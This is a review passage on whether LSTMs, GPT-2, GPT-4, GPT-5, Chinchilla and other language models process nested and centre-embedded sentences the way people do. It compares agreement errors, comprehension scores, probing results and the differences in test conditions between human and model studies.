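The main analysis used sentences with plural attractors, which usually cause people more trouble than singular ones. It compared sentences whose main and embedded subjects have the same grammatical number (congruent) with sentences whose subjects differ in number (incongruent). The network column in the table describes the original Italian network.

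| Result | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in successive sentences | almost none | few |
| Incongruent subjects caused more errors on both verbs of nested sentences | yes | yes |
| Incongruent subjects did more harm to the embedded verb than to the main verb | yes | yes |
| That harm to the embedded verb was greater in Long-Nested than in Short-Nested | yes | not reliably |
| Accuracy on the embedded verb in Long-Nested with incongruent subjects | below chance | just above chance |

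As the circuit predicts, people had more trouble with the embedded verb than with the main verb, even though the main verb is always further from its subject. Incongruent subjects hurt performance on the embedded verb more than on the main verb, and this difference was statistically significant in both Short-Nested (p = 0.02) and Long-Nested (p = 0.008).

The network's accuracy fell below chance only on the embedded verb of Long-Nested sentences, where the network usually predicted the form that matched the main subject. On the embedded verb of Short-Nested sentences, it made many errors but stayed above chance.

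The students were only marginally better than chance on the hardest Long-Nested sentences (p = 0.028), which is weak evidence that people can keep track of the grammatical number of two distant subjects at once. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, reanalysed their answers and found that the students seemed near chance when they first saw the difficult structures, even after the practice sentences.

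Incongruent subjects reduced the network's accuracy more when the embedded dependency was longer, and the same was expected of people. People made more errors on the embedded verb in Long-Nested than in Short-Nested, but the harm from incongruent subjects was not significantly greater in Long-Nested. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect. However, adding the short phrase "next to the fathers" lowered the network's accuracy from above chance to below it, and people showed no similar drop.

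In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested the English LSTM and transformers on both nested types (the next section covers the transformers). The LSTM failed on Long-Nested, as the Italian network had, scoring below chance on the embedded verb when the embedded subject differed in number from both other nouns. But in Short-Nested, it made more errors on the main verb than on the embedded one, unlike the Italian network and the Italian speakers.

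### Other explanations for the human errors

Other theories also predict trouble with the embedded verb, so the human errors do not show that people have a circuit like the network's. In dependency locality theory, the embedded verb has to connect to both its subject and its object, while the main verb connects only to its subject. In the Long-Nested sentence "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the difficulty scores are 5 at "watches" and 4 at "knows". In an ordinary Short-Nested sentence, both verbs score 3. If higher scores lead to more agreement errors, the theory explains why the embedded verb is harder in Long-Nested sentences but not in Short-Nested ones.

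One older explanation of agreement attraction fits the nested sentences poorly. In this explanation, the attractor's number spreads up the sentence's tree diagram to the phrase that contains the subject. This works for "The keys to the cabinet", where "cabinet" is part of the subject phrase. But in the nested sentences, the noun that interferes with the embedded verb is the main subject, which is higher in the tree, so its number would have to spread down.

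The main subject is also further away in the tree than "cabinet", so this explanation predicts fewer errors. But Lakretz and colleagues found more errors on the embedded verb than earlier experimenters found in Italian sentences with only a prepositional phrase.

The memory model of Lewis and Vasishth, in which readers can retrieve the wrong noun when they reach a verb, does better. It predicts that readers take longer to process embedded verbs than main verbs, partly because at an embedded verb they also have to retrieve the noun that the relative clause modifies. Lakretz and colleagues did not work out how many agreement errors this would produce.

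The model can also explain a result from self-paced reading. People read faster after a verb of the wrong number if a plural attractor came before it, but attractors have no such effect when the verb is correct. Some researchers therefore propose that readers predict the verb's number and search their memory only when the prediction fails. If the search returns a noun that matches the wrong verb, they accept the verb. Readers would then make the mistake after seeing the verb, whereas the network makes it before the verb appears, by predicting the wrong number.

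### Whether two long links are the limit

Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may differ from the network only in how many long-range dependencies they can keep open at once. The network can manage one but not two, and people may manage two but not three. As evidence, the researchers note that doubly centre-embedded sentences are almost impossible to understand, but they say the idea needs further experiments.

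However, the usual doubly centre-embedded sentence has only two long-range subject-verb dependencies. Its innermost subject and verb are next to each other:

| Sentence | Long-range subject-verb dependencies | Most subject-verb dependencies open at once |
|---|---|---|
| The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters | 2 | 2 |
| The fact that the employee who the manager hired stole supplies worried the executive | 2 | 3 |
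| The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away | 2 | 3 |
| The dog that the cat that the mouse near the cars bit chased ran away | 3 | 3 |

Most people fail to understand the sentence about the dog even without "near the cars". This is evidence against the idea that people can manage two long-range dependencies but not three. If that were the limit, they would fail only with the phrase added.

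Readers in Grodner and Gibson's experiment understood sentences like the one about the farmer much better than Vasishth and colleagues' English readers understood doubly centre-embedded ones. The two experiments used different questions, but the number of long-range dependencies cannot explain the difference.

On its own, the agreement experiment would be weaker evidence for this contrast, because people barely beat chance on the embedded verb in the hardest Long-Nested sentences. They may have known who was watching whom and still missed a wrong verb ending.

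The comparison does not settle whether the number of subjects still without verbs sets the limit, because that number reaches three in the sentence about the dog but only two in the sentence about the farmer.

The sentence about the employee is also a problem for that idea. It has the same two counts in the table as the sentence about the dog, yet Gibson reported in 1998 that people find sentences of this type easier. People also find them easier than sentences with the reverse nesting, where the clause that follows a noun like "fact" is inside the relative clause.

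Lakretz and colleagues acknowledge that the network's circuit does not predict these differences or the advantage of a pronoun as the innermost subject. But they found that the choice of noun phrase affects the network in simpler sentences. Its error rate was 22% higher on sentences like "The boy that the mother likes is smiling" than on the same sentences with "she" instead of "the mother".

The circuit implies that the middle dependency will fail in doubly centre-embedded sentences, such as "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran". Short-range units can connect "mouse" with "bit", and long-range units can connect "dog" with "ran", but no units remain to carry the number of "cat" to "chased". Lakretz and colleagues note that English readers also tend not to notice when the middle verb is missing. But the number units store only whether a subject is singular or plural. A reader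 could forget that "cat" is singular and still expect it to have a verb, so losing the number does not explain why people overlook the missing verb.

### Whether the network's limit comes from its design

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proved in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* that recurrent networks can handle much more nesting with few units. Their proof concerns strings with several kinds of brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Nested subjects and verbs follow the same order, so the fixed size of the memory a recurrent network carries from word to word may not explain why it fails so early.

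Suppose there are *k* kinds of bracket and at most *m* can be open at once. A simple method gives the network a separate unit for every possible list of open brackets. With 100,000 kinds and a maximum of three open, it would need about 10²⁰ units. Hewitt and colleagues showed how to build an LSTM that needs only

3*m*⌈log₂ *k*⌉ − *m*

units, where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For the same example, this comes to 150.

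Their design divides the memory into *m* slots. When a bracket opens, the input gate lets its code into the first empty slot and the forget gate preserves the others. When a bracket closes, the forget gate clears the last filled slot. The code is short because *n* binary digits can distinguish 2ⁿ kinds of bracket.

Hewitt and colleagues also proved that no design can do much better. The memory has to distinguish *kᵐ* possible lists of open brackets. If it has *d* units that each store *p* bits, it can be in at most 2ᵈᵖ states, so *d* must be at least *m* log₂ *k* / *p*.

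Agreement in number needs only two kinds of bracket, one for singular and one for plural. With *k* = 2 and *m* = 3, the formula gives six units. A real language model also has to identify the subjects and match them to their verbs, but remembering whether each of three subjects is singular or plural could take only a tiny part of a network with 1,300 units.

The proof shows that suitable connections exist, but it doesn't show that a network will learn them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs of the size the formula gives on strings with up to 128 kinds of bracket and at most three or five brackets open at once. After training on 20 million symbols, the networks predicted closing brackets with an error below 0.0001. The test strings were up to twice as long as any in training but had the same maximum depth.

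Networks do much worse when the test sentences are more deeply nested than those in training. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained six types of recurrent network on artificial languages with singular and plural nouns and verbs. The researchers could lengthen a sentence without nesting it more deeply by adding filler words that were neither singular nor plural. Training sentences had at most five subject-verb pairs, one inside another (an embedding depth of 4), while test sentences had up to ten.

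The networks handled longer distances than those in training, but none reliably handled deeper nesting. With a single subject-verb pair, for example, an LSTM trained on at most 16 filler words in a row still chose the right verb form after 32. Even networks with a built-in stack failed on deeper sentences, although one type was almost perfect at the depths and distances it was trained on. On the deeper sentences, the LSTMs did best on the innermost verbs, sometimes did well on the outermost one, and did poorly on those in the middle. Larkin and Burns's students also had the most trouble with the middle pairs.

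In an LSTM trained on the deepest sentences, a single unit could carry the grammatical number of three subjects at once. Large differences in its activity represented one subject's number, and smaller differences represented the others. When Lakretz and colleagues removed this unit, accuracy on the outer verbs of sentences with two or three subject-verb pairs fell to about chance or below for singular subjects. However, with twelve filler words between one noun or verb and the next, the unit could no longer keep the outer subject's number, even in sentences with only two pairs.

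A recurrent network can therefore learn to store the grammatical number of several subjects at once if its training sentences require it. The Italian network is probably limited to one distant subject because it was trained on Wikipedia, where sentences like those in Long-Nested are rare. Learning to store two would hardly have improved its predictions, since one is enough for nearly every sentence.

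People rarely encounter such sentences either. In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues argue that the network did not receive less language than people do, because its 80 million words are more than twice what children hear in their first three years. But the adult students in Milan had nearly 15 years of education on average, so they had heard and read much more than a three-year-old. Unlike the network, they had also practised on the same types of sentence just before the test.

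## Transformers and large language models on nested sentences

Unlike LSTMs, transformers can directly access every earlier word. Researchers first tested them on nested sentences using GPT-2, released in 2019, and later using much larger models that can answer questions about a sentence. The later models scored much higher, but the tests had also changed.

### GPT-2 and verb agreement

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English versions of Short-Nested and Long-Nested. Their 2022 paper from the previous section is a later version of this study. A Short-Nested sentence begins "The keys that the man holds are", and a Long-Nested version adds "near the cabinet" after "man". The researchers scored GPT-2 on its word probabilities, as in the earlier agreement tests,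 and gave it no instructions or examples.

On Short-Nested, the largest GPT-2 was close to perfect on both verbs. The smaller ones made more errors on the main verb than on the embedded one, but no more than 20% when the subjects differed in number. On Long-Nested, all four sizes stayed above chance on the main verb. On the embedded verb, they fell below chance only when the embedded subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". Without the three added words, "near the cabinets", they made almost no errors on that verb.

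Unlike the LSTM, GPT-2 did not fail in the mirror-image condition, where a plural embedded subject comes between two singular nouns. Both conditions have the same structure and number of open dependencies, so a limit on open dependencies cannot explain why GPT-2 failed in only one.

A preference for plural verbs is part of the explanation. Every model in the study made more errors when the subject was singular. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this is because English marks the singular verb with an ending ("holds"), whereas Italian marks the plural. The Italian LSTMs had the opposite bias. The preference can't fully explain GPT-2's failure, because GPT-2 did not fail when all three nouns were singular. The failure seems to have required two misleading nouns as well.

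In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) describes the drop as if it affected the long sentences in general, but it occurred on only one verb in one condition. Lampinen later got much better results from larger models by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which the next section discusses.

Transformers also differ from one another on this kind of sentence. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested them on 48 sets of sentences with one object-extracted relative clause, in which the main subject could interfere with the embedded verb, as in Short-Nested. Most of the models reproduced the best-known effect that attractors have on people. But their predictions differed on the other comparisons and included many effects that people do not show.

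### GPT-4 and questions about who did what

In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Hardt (2025) asked GPT-4 (2023), its predecessor GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3 (2024) what nested sentences meant. Hardt ran the tests in November and December 2024. A program built the sentences by drawing at random from seven nouns and five verbs, so the meanings of the words gave no clue to the answer. A typical sentence at depth 2 was "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy", and the only acceptable answer to "Who hit who?" was "the driver hit the student".

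That question concerns the innermost clause, where the subject is right next to its verb. A model could answer it by finding the verb and taking the two nouns before it. Hardt therefore also asked about the next clause out ("Who saw who?"). A further test added an adjective to some nouns, so that counting back a fixed number of words would no longer work. In the last test, GPT-4 judged whether sentences were grammatical, and half of them lacked a verb. Each setting used 200 sentences. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

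| Test | Solved examples in the prompt | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost clause | 0 | 100 | 50 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| Innermost clause | 5 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 84.5 |
| Next clause out | 0 | – | 16.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Next clause out | 5 | – | 90.5 | 98 | 41 |
| Next clause out | 25 | – | 99.5 | 100 | 84 |
| Next clause out, some nouns with adjectives | 5 | – | 99.5 | 74 | 26 |
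| Next clause out, some nouns with adjectives | 15 | – | 95 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Missing verb | 0 | – | 40.5 | 41 | 49.5 |
| Missing verb | 10 | – | 83.5 | 66.5 | 59 |

Without examples, GPT-4's accuracy dropped sharply between depth 1 and depth 2, much as human accuracy does. Hardt inspected ten of its wrong answers at depth 2, and all of them named the right subject but the wrong object. With five examples, the sharp drop disappeared.

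The other models did worse. Five examples raised GPT-3.5's score at depth 2 from 35.5% to 88.5%, but lowered the larger Llama 3's from 64% to 46.5%. The smaller Llama 3 scored below 1% even at depth 1. Answers had to match the expected wording exactly, so that model was probably failing at the format as well as the grammar.

Hardt's title refers to the distinction between competence and performance. If a model has learned the rules of English and has fewer memory limits than people, its answers might reveal those rules more directly than human answers do. On this view, the examples clarify the task for GPT-4, which had already learned how nested clauses work.

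There are two problems with that. First, GPT-4 answered every depth-1 question correctly without examples, so it evidently understood the question and the required form of the answer. Second, the examples always had the same depth as the test sentence. At a given depth, the right nouns are always in the same positions, such as the first and second nouns for "Who saw who?" at depth 2. A model could learn that rule from the examples without working out how the clauses fit together. The adjectives prevent it from finding the answer by counting words, but not by counting nouns. Hardt acknowledges that GPT-4 might just be good at learning from examples, and calls the evidence far from conclusive. A test with examples at depths 1 and 2 and questions at depth 4 would have distinguished better between the two explanations.

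The missing-verb results are weaker than the comprehension results. GPT-4 performed at or below chance at every depth, whether it was given no examples or five. But the much smaller GPT-2 gives the next word a lower probability when the middle verb is missing, as described earlier. A model's word probabilities may therefore contain information that does not show up in its explicit judgements.

Hardt also gave nine people four sentences at each depth from 1 to 3, with questions modelled on the ones for GPT-4. They answered 89%, 61% and 53% correctly. In this small, informal survey, people did a little better than GPT-4 without examples at depth 2, and far worse than GPT-4 with five examples.

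### People and 31 models on the same questions

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. One kind was doubly centre-embedded, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". For these sentences, the question was always about the innermost clause ("Who did the student like?"). A matched right-branching version, "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat", had the same meaning.

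The human participants were native English speakers recruited online. Each word appeared for 400 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 milliseconds, so nobody could reread. The question then stayed on screen for five seconds, and a missing answer counted as wrong. After two practice items, each person saw one test sentence and answered one question, so they could not get used to the structure. Ten people saw each sentence, and the study collected 5,380 answers.

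Amouyal and colleagues gave the models the whole sentence at once, after a few solved examples with at most one embedded clause. They averaged each model's results over eight versions of the prompt. Some of the models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is usually called reasoning or thinking. The researchers tested these models with reasoning on and off, except for OpenAI's reasoning models, where users cannot turn it off. For those, they compared low and high effort.

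People correctly answered 32.3% of the questions about doubly centre-embedded sentences, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, correctly answered 98%. The table shows some of the models. The first two score columns are for reasoning off or at low effort.

| Model | Doubly centre-embedded | Right-branching | Change on centre-embedded with reasoning on, or at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
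| GPT-5 (2025) | 98% | 95% | 0 points |
| o3 (2025) | 98% | 95% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 90% | 88% | no reasoning mode |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters (2024) | 88% | 80% | no reasoning mode |
| o4-mini (2025) | 69% | 88% | +13 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion (2025) | 69% | 84% | +19 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion (2025) | 49% | 89% | +35 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion (2025) | 52% | 77% | −27 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion (2025) | 38% | 50% | no reasoning mode |
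| Llama 3.2, 1 billion (2024) | 33% | 83% | no reasoning mode |

Reasoning made no difference to GPT-5 or o3, which had almost no errors left to correct. It helped most of the medium-sized models but made the smallest one worse. GPT-4.1 and the largest Llama did well without it, so a model does not need to write out steps to answer this question at depth 2.

Most of the smaller models did worse on the nested version than on the right-branching one, as people do, but the strongest models did not. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that a model resembles people in this respect only if it is neither too weak nor too strong. The smallest Llama scored about the same as people on the nested sentences and 83% on the right-branching ones, so it could handle the words and the task but had trouble with the nesting.

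The human score of 32.3% should be interpreted with caution. The same study included sentences with one embedded clause, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", followed by yes-or-no questions like "Did the barber climb the mountain?" People scored 36.9% on those, below the 50% expected from guessing. Grodner and Gibson's participants, who read similar sentences at their own pace, answered 78% to 85% correctly. The fixed speed and the five-second limit must account for some of the difference. They also seem to have reduced the usual difference between depth 1 and depth 2, which was less than five points here.

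GPT-5 did not do well on garden-path sentences at low effort, scoring 46.8%. High effort raised its scores on the four types by between 29 and 55 points. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested sentences tax working memory, which the models have plenty of, while garden-path sentences require a reader to discard a mistaken interpretation, though they say this still needs testing. Lappin likewise attributes the models' advantage to their greater capacity for retaining information. But access to the words is not enough, since GPT-2 had access to every word of the Long-Nested sentences and still chose the wrong verb.

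### Deeper nesting and implausible sentences

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduced CenterBench, a harder test with 360 sentences at depths 1 to 6 and 9,720 questions. Half of the sentences are plausible, such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". In the other half, each noun is paired with a verb that suits a different noun in the sentence, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". A model that used only grammar should do equally well on both halves.

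Each noun in a sentence has six questions. The easy ones are about what the noun did and who acted on it. The medium ones are about how many entities the sentence mentions and what "the entity that was startled" did. The hard ones are about what series of events led to an action and what consequence it had.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024). Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6, depending on the model. The decline was steady, with no sudden collapse at depth 2 or any other depth.

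Plausibility made little difference at depths 1 and 2. From depth 3 onwards, the models did better on plausible sentences, and by depth 6 the average gap exceeded nine points. The gap was much larger for questions about what a noun did, which the models answered correctly 78.8% of the time for plausible sentences and 51.2% for implausible ones. On questions about consequences, they did better with implausible sentences (20.4% correct) than with plausible ones (14.8%).

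The growing gap shows that the models use plausibility. Madhusudan and colleagues interpret it as the point at which models abandon structure for associations between words, but a system that always combined structure and plausibility would also depend more on plausibility as the structure became harder to follow. People use meaning this way too, as Larkin and Burns's students did at depth 2.

All three model families improved with reasoning. DeepSeek's reasoning version was a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Claude's results show how much the results depended on the question. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

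| Questions | Depth | Plausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 99.2 | 100 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Easy | 2 | 88.4 | 99.5 | 81.8 | 93.4 |
| Easy | 6 | 80.9 | 94.6 | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Medium | 2 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 66.1 |
| Medium | 6 | 55.7 | 84.1 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Hard | 1 | 44.5 | 73.3 | 51.2 | 58.3 |
| Hard | 2 | 47.3 | 78.9 | 50.7 | 71.7 |
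| Hard | 6 | 18.0 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 60.8 |

On the easy questions, reasoning removed nearly all of the effect of depth and most of the effect of plausibility. Accuracy on implausible sentences with six nested clauses rose from 43.0% to 91.9%. But for Gemini and DeepSeek, reasoning helped more with plausible sentences than implausible ones.

Reasoning could also make answers worse. When counting the entities in a sentence, Claude and DeepSeek sometimes reached the right number and then replaced it with a wrong one. In one implausible sentence, Gemini declined to name the teacher as the one who read the mailman his rights, although the grammar was unambiguous. DeepSeek answered the same question correctly after generating 3,498 tokens, and Claude after 601.

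### How the 2025 scores fit together

GPT-5's 98% and CenterBench's 24% to 52% come from very different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Amouyal and colleagues asked one kind of question, about the innermost clause, in sentences at depth 2. The low CenterBench figures are averages over all six question types, which cover every noun in sentences at depth 6. They also come from models that were not using reasoning, whereas GPT-5 always uses some.

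The two studies roughly agree when compared at the same depth and on similar questions. The closest match in CenterBench is the easy questions at depth 2. With reasoning, Claude scored 99.5% on plausible sentences and 93.4% on implausible ones, and GPT-5's score fell between the two. Without reasoning, Claude scored 88.4% and 81.8%, not far from GPT-4.1's 90%.

The hard questions lower the CenterBench averages, but this has little to do with nesting. Even at depth 1, Claude got fewer than half of them right in plausible sentences, compared with 99.2% of the easy questions. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected answer to a question about the consequence of the dog's involvement is "none", but a reader could reasonably answer that there was barking. Madhusudan and colleagues checked the automatic scoring by hand for the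 plausible sentences and found it 98.95% accurate. Their check covered how well the program matched responses to the expected answers, but not whether other answers were also sensible.

Depth still matters after allowing for all this. On the easy questions about implausible sentences, Claude without reasoning lost more than half its accuracy between depth 1 and depth 6. GPT-4's accuracy on the next clause out also fell from 100% at depth 3 to 84% at depth 4, even with 25 examples. These models had no hard limit at two or three open dependencies, but they became less reliable as the number grew.

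These comprehension tests only cover models released in 2025 or earlier. Even the version of the study that Amouyal and colleagues published in 2026 has GPT-5 among its strongest models. Newer models could hardly improve on GPT-5's result at depth 2, but plenty of room remained at depths 3 to 6.

HypotaxBench, an undated personal project, scores 34 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.3 and Qwen 3.5, on how deeply they can nest clauses in a sentence they write. A version of Qwen 3.5 reached 24 levels, while the older Claude 3.5 Haiku reached two. These levels include clauses added at the end of other clauses, which people also find easy to add, so the figures cannot be compared with depths of centre embedding.

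### What researchers find inside the models

A model's answers don't reveal how it represents a nested sentence. One way to investigate is with a structural probe, a simple formula that tries to recover the grammatical links between words from the model's internal activity. In a given layer, the model represents word *i* as a long list of numbers, h*ᵢ*. The probe calculates a distance between two words:

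distance(*i*, *j*) = ‖B(h*ᵢ* − h*ⱼ*)‖²

Training adjusts the matrix B until this distance is close to the number of grammatical links on the path between the two words. For a new sentence, the probe picks the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. Researchers then check whether the link between a subject and its verb is in that set.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues trained such probes on the internal activity of BERT-large (2018), Llama 2 and Mistral (both 2023, 7 billion parameters each) as the models processed ordinary web text. They then tested the probes on 80,000 artificial sentences, including centre-embedded ones at depths 1 to 3.

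The probes recovered the link between the innermost subject and verb less often as more clauses surrounded it, even though the two words are always adjacent. Within any one sentence, however, the probes did better on inner links than on outer ones. The outer links are longer, and the probes were much less accurate on longer links even without nesting. Separating the subject from the verb by a few adverbs lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points in simple sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", which have no nested clause or second noun.

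The probes therefore got steadily worse from the inside out, whereas people have the most trouble with the middle pairs.

Attractors also made the probes less accurate. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe often linked the verb to both nouns, and its analyses were wrong more often than right. Each additional phrase like "beside the fox" lowered accuracy further. Attractors caused more errors when they matched the subject in number, because they were then possible subjects for the verb. In agreement tests, by contrast, attractors cause more errors when they differ from the subject in number.

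The probe's result does not show that the models themselves misunderstand "The mouse by the cat moves". Even the English LSTM usually chose the right verb after a phrase of this kind. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which biases the probe towards short links. They add that a model may store grammar in a form that a linear formula cannot capture.

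Conversely, a probe can recover information that the model never uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests for use directly. One experiment trained a very small transformer to choose verb forms in sentences with prepositional phrases as attractors. A probe could recover the subject's number at least 99% of the time. Blocking the connection that carries information from the subject to the verb position cut the model's accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model also used a connection in another layer, and accuracy collapsed only when both were blocked. This transformer therefore retrieved the subject's number at the verb position, instead of carrying it forward through the sentence as the LSTM did. Whether large models do the same in doubly nested sentences is unknown.

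In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a more general measure, intrinsic dimension, as a sign of how complex sentences are for a model. A model may use thousands of numbers to represent a sentence, but its representations of a set of similar sentences vary in far fewer independent ways. The intrinsic dimension is the number of those ways. The researchers estimated it at every layer, from the model's representation of the last word, in six models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

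Baroni and colleagues compared many pairs of centre-embedded and right-branching sentences, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" and "The politicians advised ...". In the earlier layers, the centre-embedded sentences had a higher intrinsic dimension. In later layers the difference disappeared, and in four of the six models it reversed. They suggest that the early difference comes from matching the main subject to its distant verb. They link the later reversal to the last word, which is inside the relative clause only in the right-branching version.

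The words of the centre-embedded sentences were also less predictable on average for all six models. However, the sentences go no deeper than one embedded clause, so they do not test the depth at which people fail. The two versions also differ in extraction as well as position, since the centre-embedded clause is object-extracted and the right-branching one is subject-extracted.

To test whether the extra complexity affected the models' output, the researchers removed one layer at a time and checked whether the predicted next word changed. Removing a layer disrupted predictions about equally for centre-embedded and right-branching sentences.

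## Whether human and model scores measure the same thing

On doubly centre-embedded sentences, GPT-5 answered 98% of the questions correctly and people answered 32%. On one verb in the Italian experiment, the LSTM scored below chance and people scored just above it. In both cases the people and the model were tested under different conditions, which may explain some of the gap. The table sets out the main comparisons, including two from studies not mentioned earlier. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked people and models whether sentences were grammatical. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) tested models on the same material by comparing probabilities. For these two studies, the last column counts only the centre-embedded sentences.

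| Who or what took the test | Task | Chance level | Practice or examples | Time and access to the sentence | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian speakers (Lakretz and colleagues) | Notice a verb with the wrong number | 50%, if people guess "correct" and "incorrect" equally often | 40 sentences before each session, feedback after every answer | Half a second per word, no rereading | 61 people, 540 sentences each |
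| Italian LSTM (Lakretz and colleagues) | Give the right verb form the higher probability | 50% | None | Reads once, word by word | 4,096 sentences of each type |
| Chinchilla (Lampinen) | Give the right verb form the higher probability | 50% | None, or two or eight correct sentences | Can consult every earlier word | Three different sets of example sentences |
| People (Amouyal and colleagues) | Answer a question about the innermost clause | 50%, if there are two answers to choose from | Two practice items | Half a second per word, no rereading, five seconds to answer | 400 people, one sentence each |
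| 31 models (Amouyal and colleagues) | The same | The same | A few easier questions with their answers | Whole sentence, no time limit | 40 sentences, up to eight prompts each |
| GPT-4 (Hardt) | Write out who did what to whom | 17% at depth 2, 5% at depth 4 | Up to 30 solved questions of the same depth | Whole sentence, no time limit | 200 sentences per setting |
| People (Madhusudan and colleagues) | Answer six questions about one noun | Varies by question | No earlier nested sentence | Online form | 24 people, one sentence each |
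| People (Dentella and colleagues) | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 50% | Each sentence comes up ten times | Sentence on screen with the question | 10 people, 100 judgements each |
| Three OpenAI models (Dentella and colleagues) | The same | 50% | Each sentence comes up ten times | Whole sentence, no time limit | 100 judgements each |
| GPT-3 models (Hu and colleagues) | Give the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability | 50% | None | Whole sentence, no time limit | 10 pairs |

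The chance levels for GPT-4 assume that it names two different nouns from the sentence at random. There are six ways to do this with three nouns (depth 2) and twenty with five (depth 4). A score of 20% is therefore close to chance at depth 2 but well above it at depth 4.

### Choosing a verb and noticing a wrong one

In an agreement test, a model gets full credit whenever the right verb form is more probable than the wrong one, however small the difference. If a model gives the right form 55% of the two forms' combined probability in every sentence, its accuracy is 100%. If that share drops to 45%, its accuracy drops to zero. People's responses vary from one moment to the next, so someone with equally weak preferences would probably get about half the sentences right in both cases. A small change in preference can therefore move a model from above chance to far below it, even though the same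 change would barely affect a human score. Lakretz and colleagues also calculated the share itself, which shows how strong the preference is.

The Italian speakers had to notice a wrong verb, and their scores depended partly on how willing they were to call a sentence incorrect. Someone who could not tell right verbs from wrong ones, but pressed "incorrect" 60% of the time, would miss only 40% of the wrong verbs and appear to perform above chance. At least a third of the sentences, and possibly as many as two thirds, contained a mistake, so people had some reason to favor "incorrect". The scores of people who prefer to accept sentences would understate their ability.

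Researchers usually correct for a general bias towards answering "incorrect" by counting how often people also reject correct sentences. Lakretz and colleagues reported those errors separately, because a false alarm in a correct sentence cannot be assigned to either verb. The result on the hardest Long-Nested sentences, where people barely beat 50%, may therefore reflect this bias. The finding that people miss more errors on the embedded verb than on the main one is safer, since the bias would affect both verbs.

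The students' task was also harder than the network's in one way, because they had to watch for mistakes of meaning as well as agreement. But it was easier in another way. As Lampinen points out, the students could respond at any time up to the end of the sentence, whereas the network had to give its answer before the verb appeared.

### Practice and examples

The Italian speakers practised and got feedback, while GPT-2 was tested on the English versions of the sentences with no preparation. Lampinen tried to correct for this difference by testing Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters, on the embedded verb of Long-Nested sentences. With no preparation, Chinchilla did worse than chance in two of the eight combinations of singular and plural nouns.

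Lampinen then put two correct sentences of the easier Short-Nested kind, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy", before each test sentence. Chinchilla now made fewer errors than the Italian speakers in all eight combinations. With eight preceding sentences, one or two of them Long-Nested, its error rate stayed below 10% throughout. A 7-billion-parameter version also beat the human scores. None of the test sentences appeared in the training text.

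The examples probably did not teach Chinchilla how nesting works, because it still did much better than people when all eight examples were sentences like "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", where one dependency ends before the next begins. Lampinen argues that models learn from internet text, which includes careless and deliberately bad grammar, so a few correct sentences signal that more will follow. One objection is that Chinchilla managed the easier combinations without any such signal. Lampinen replies that a constant preference for one verb form causes the most errors where the evidence for the right form is weakest. GPT-2's preference for plural verbs is consistent with this reply.

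Nesting depth still affected Chinchilla's accuracy. Adding a plural subject at the front, which created another level of nesting, sharply raised its error rate in the hardest combination. Adding two plural phrases just before the verb raised the rate only modestly, to less than 20%. Even with the extra level of nesting, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people did without it.

Lampinen also checked whether the students improved during the experiment. Each of the 55 who completed it saw the hardest combination with a wrong embedded verb only five times. Errors seemed to fall with repetition, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). These results remove most of the support for the claim that people handle Long-Nested sentences better than transformers. They do not measure how much better Chinchilla is, because the people and the model still did different tasks in different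 languages.

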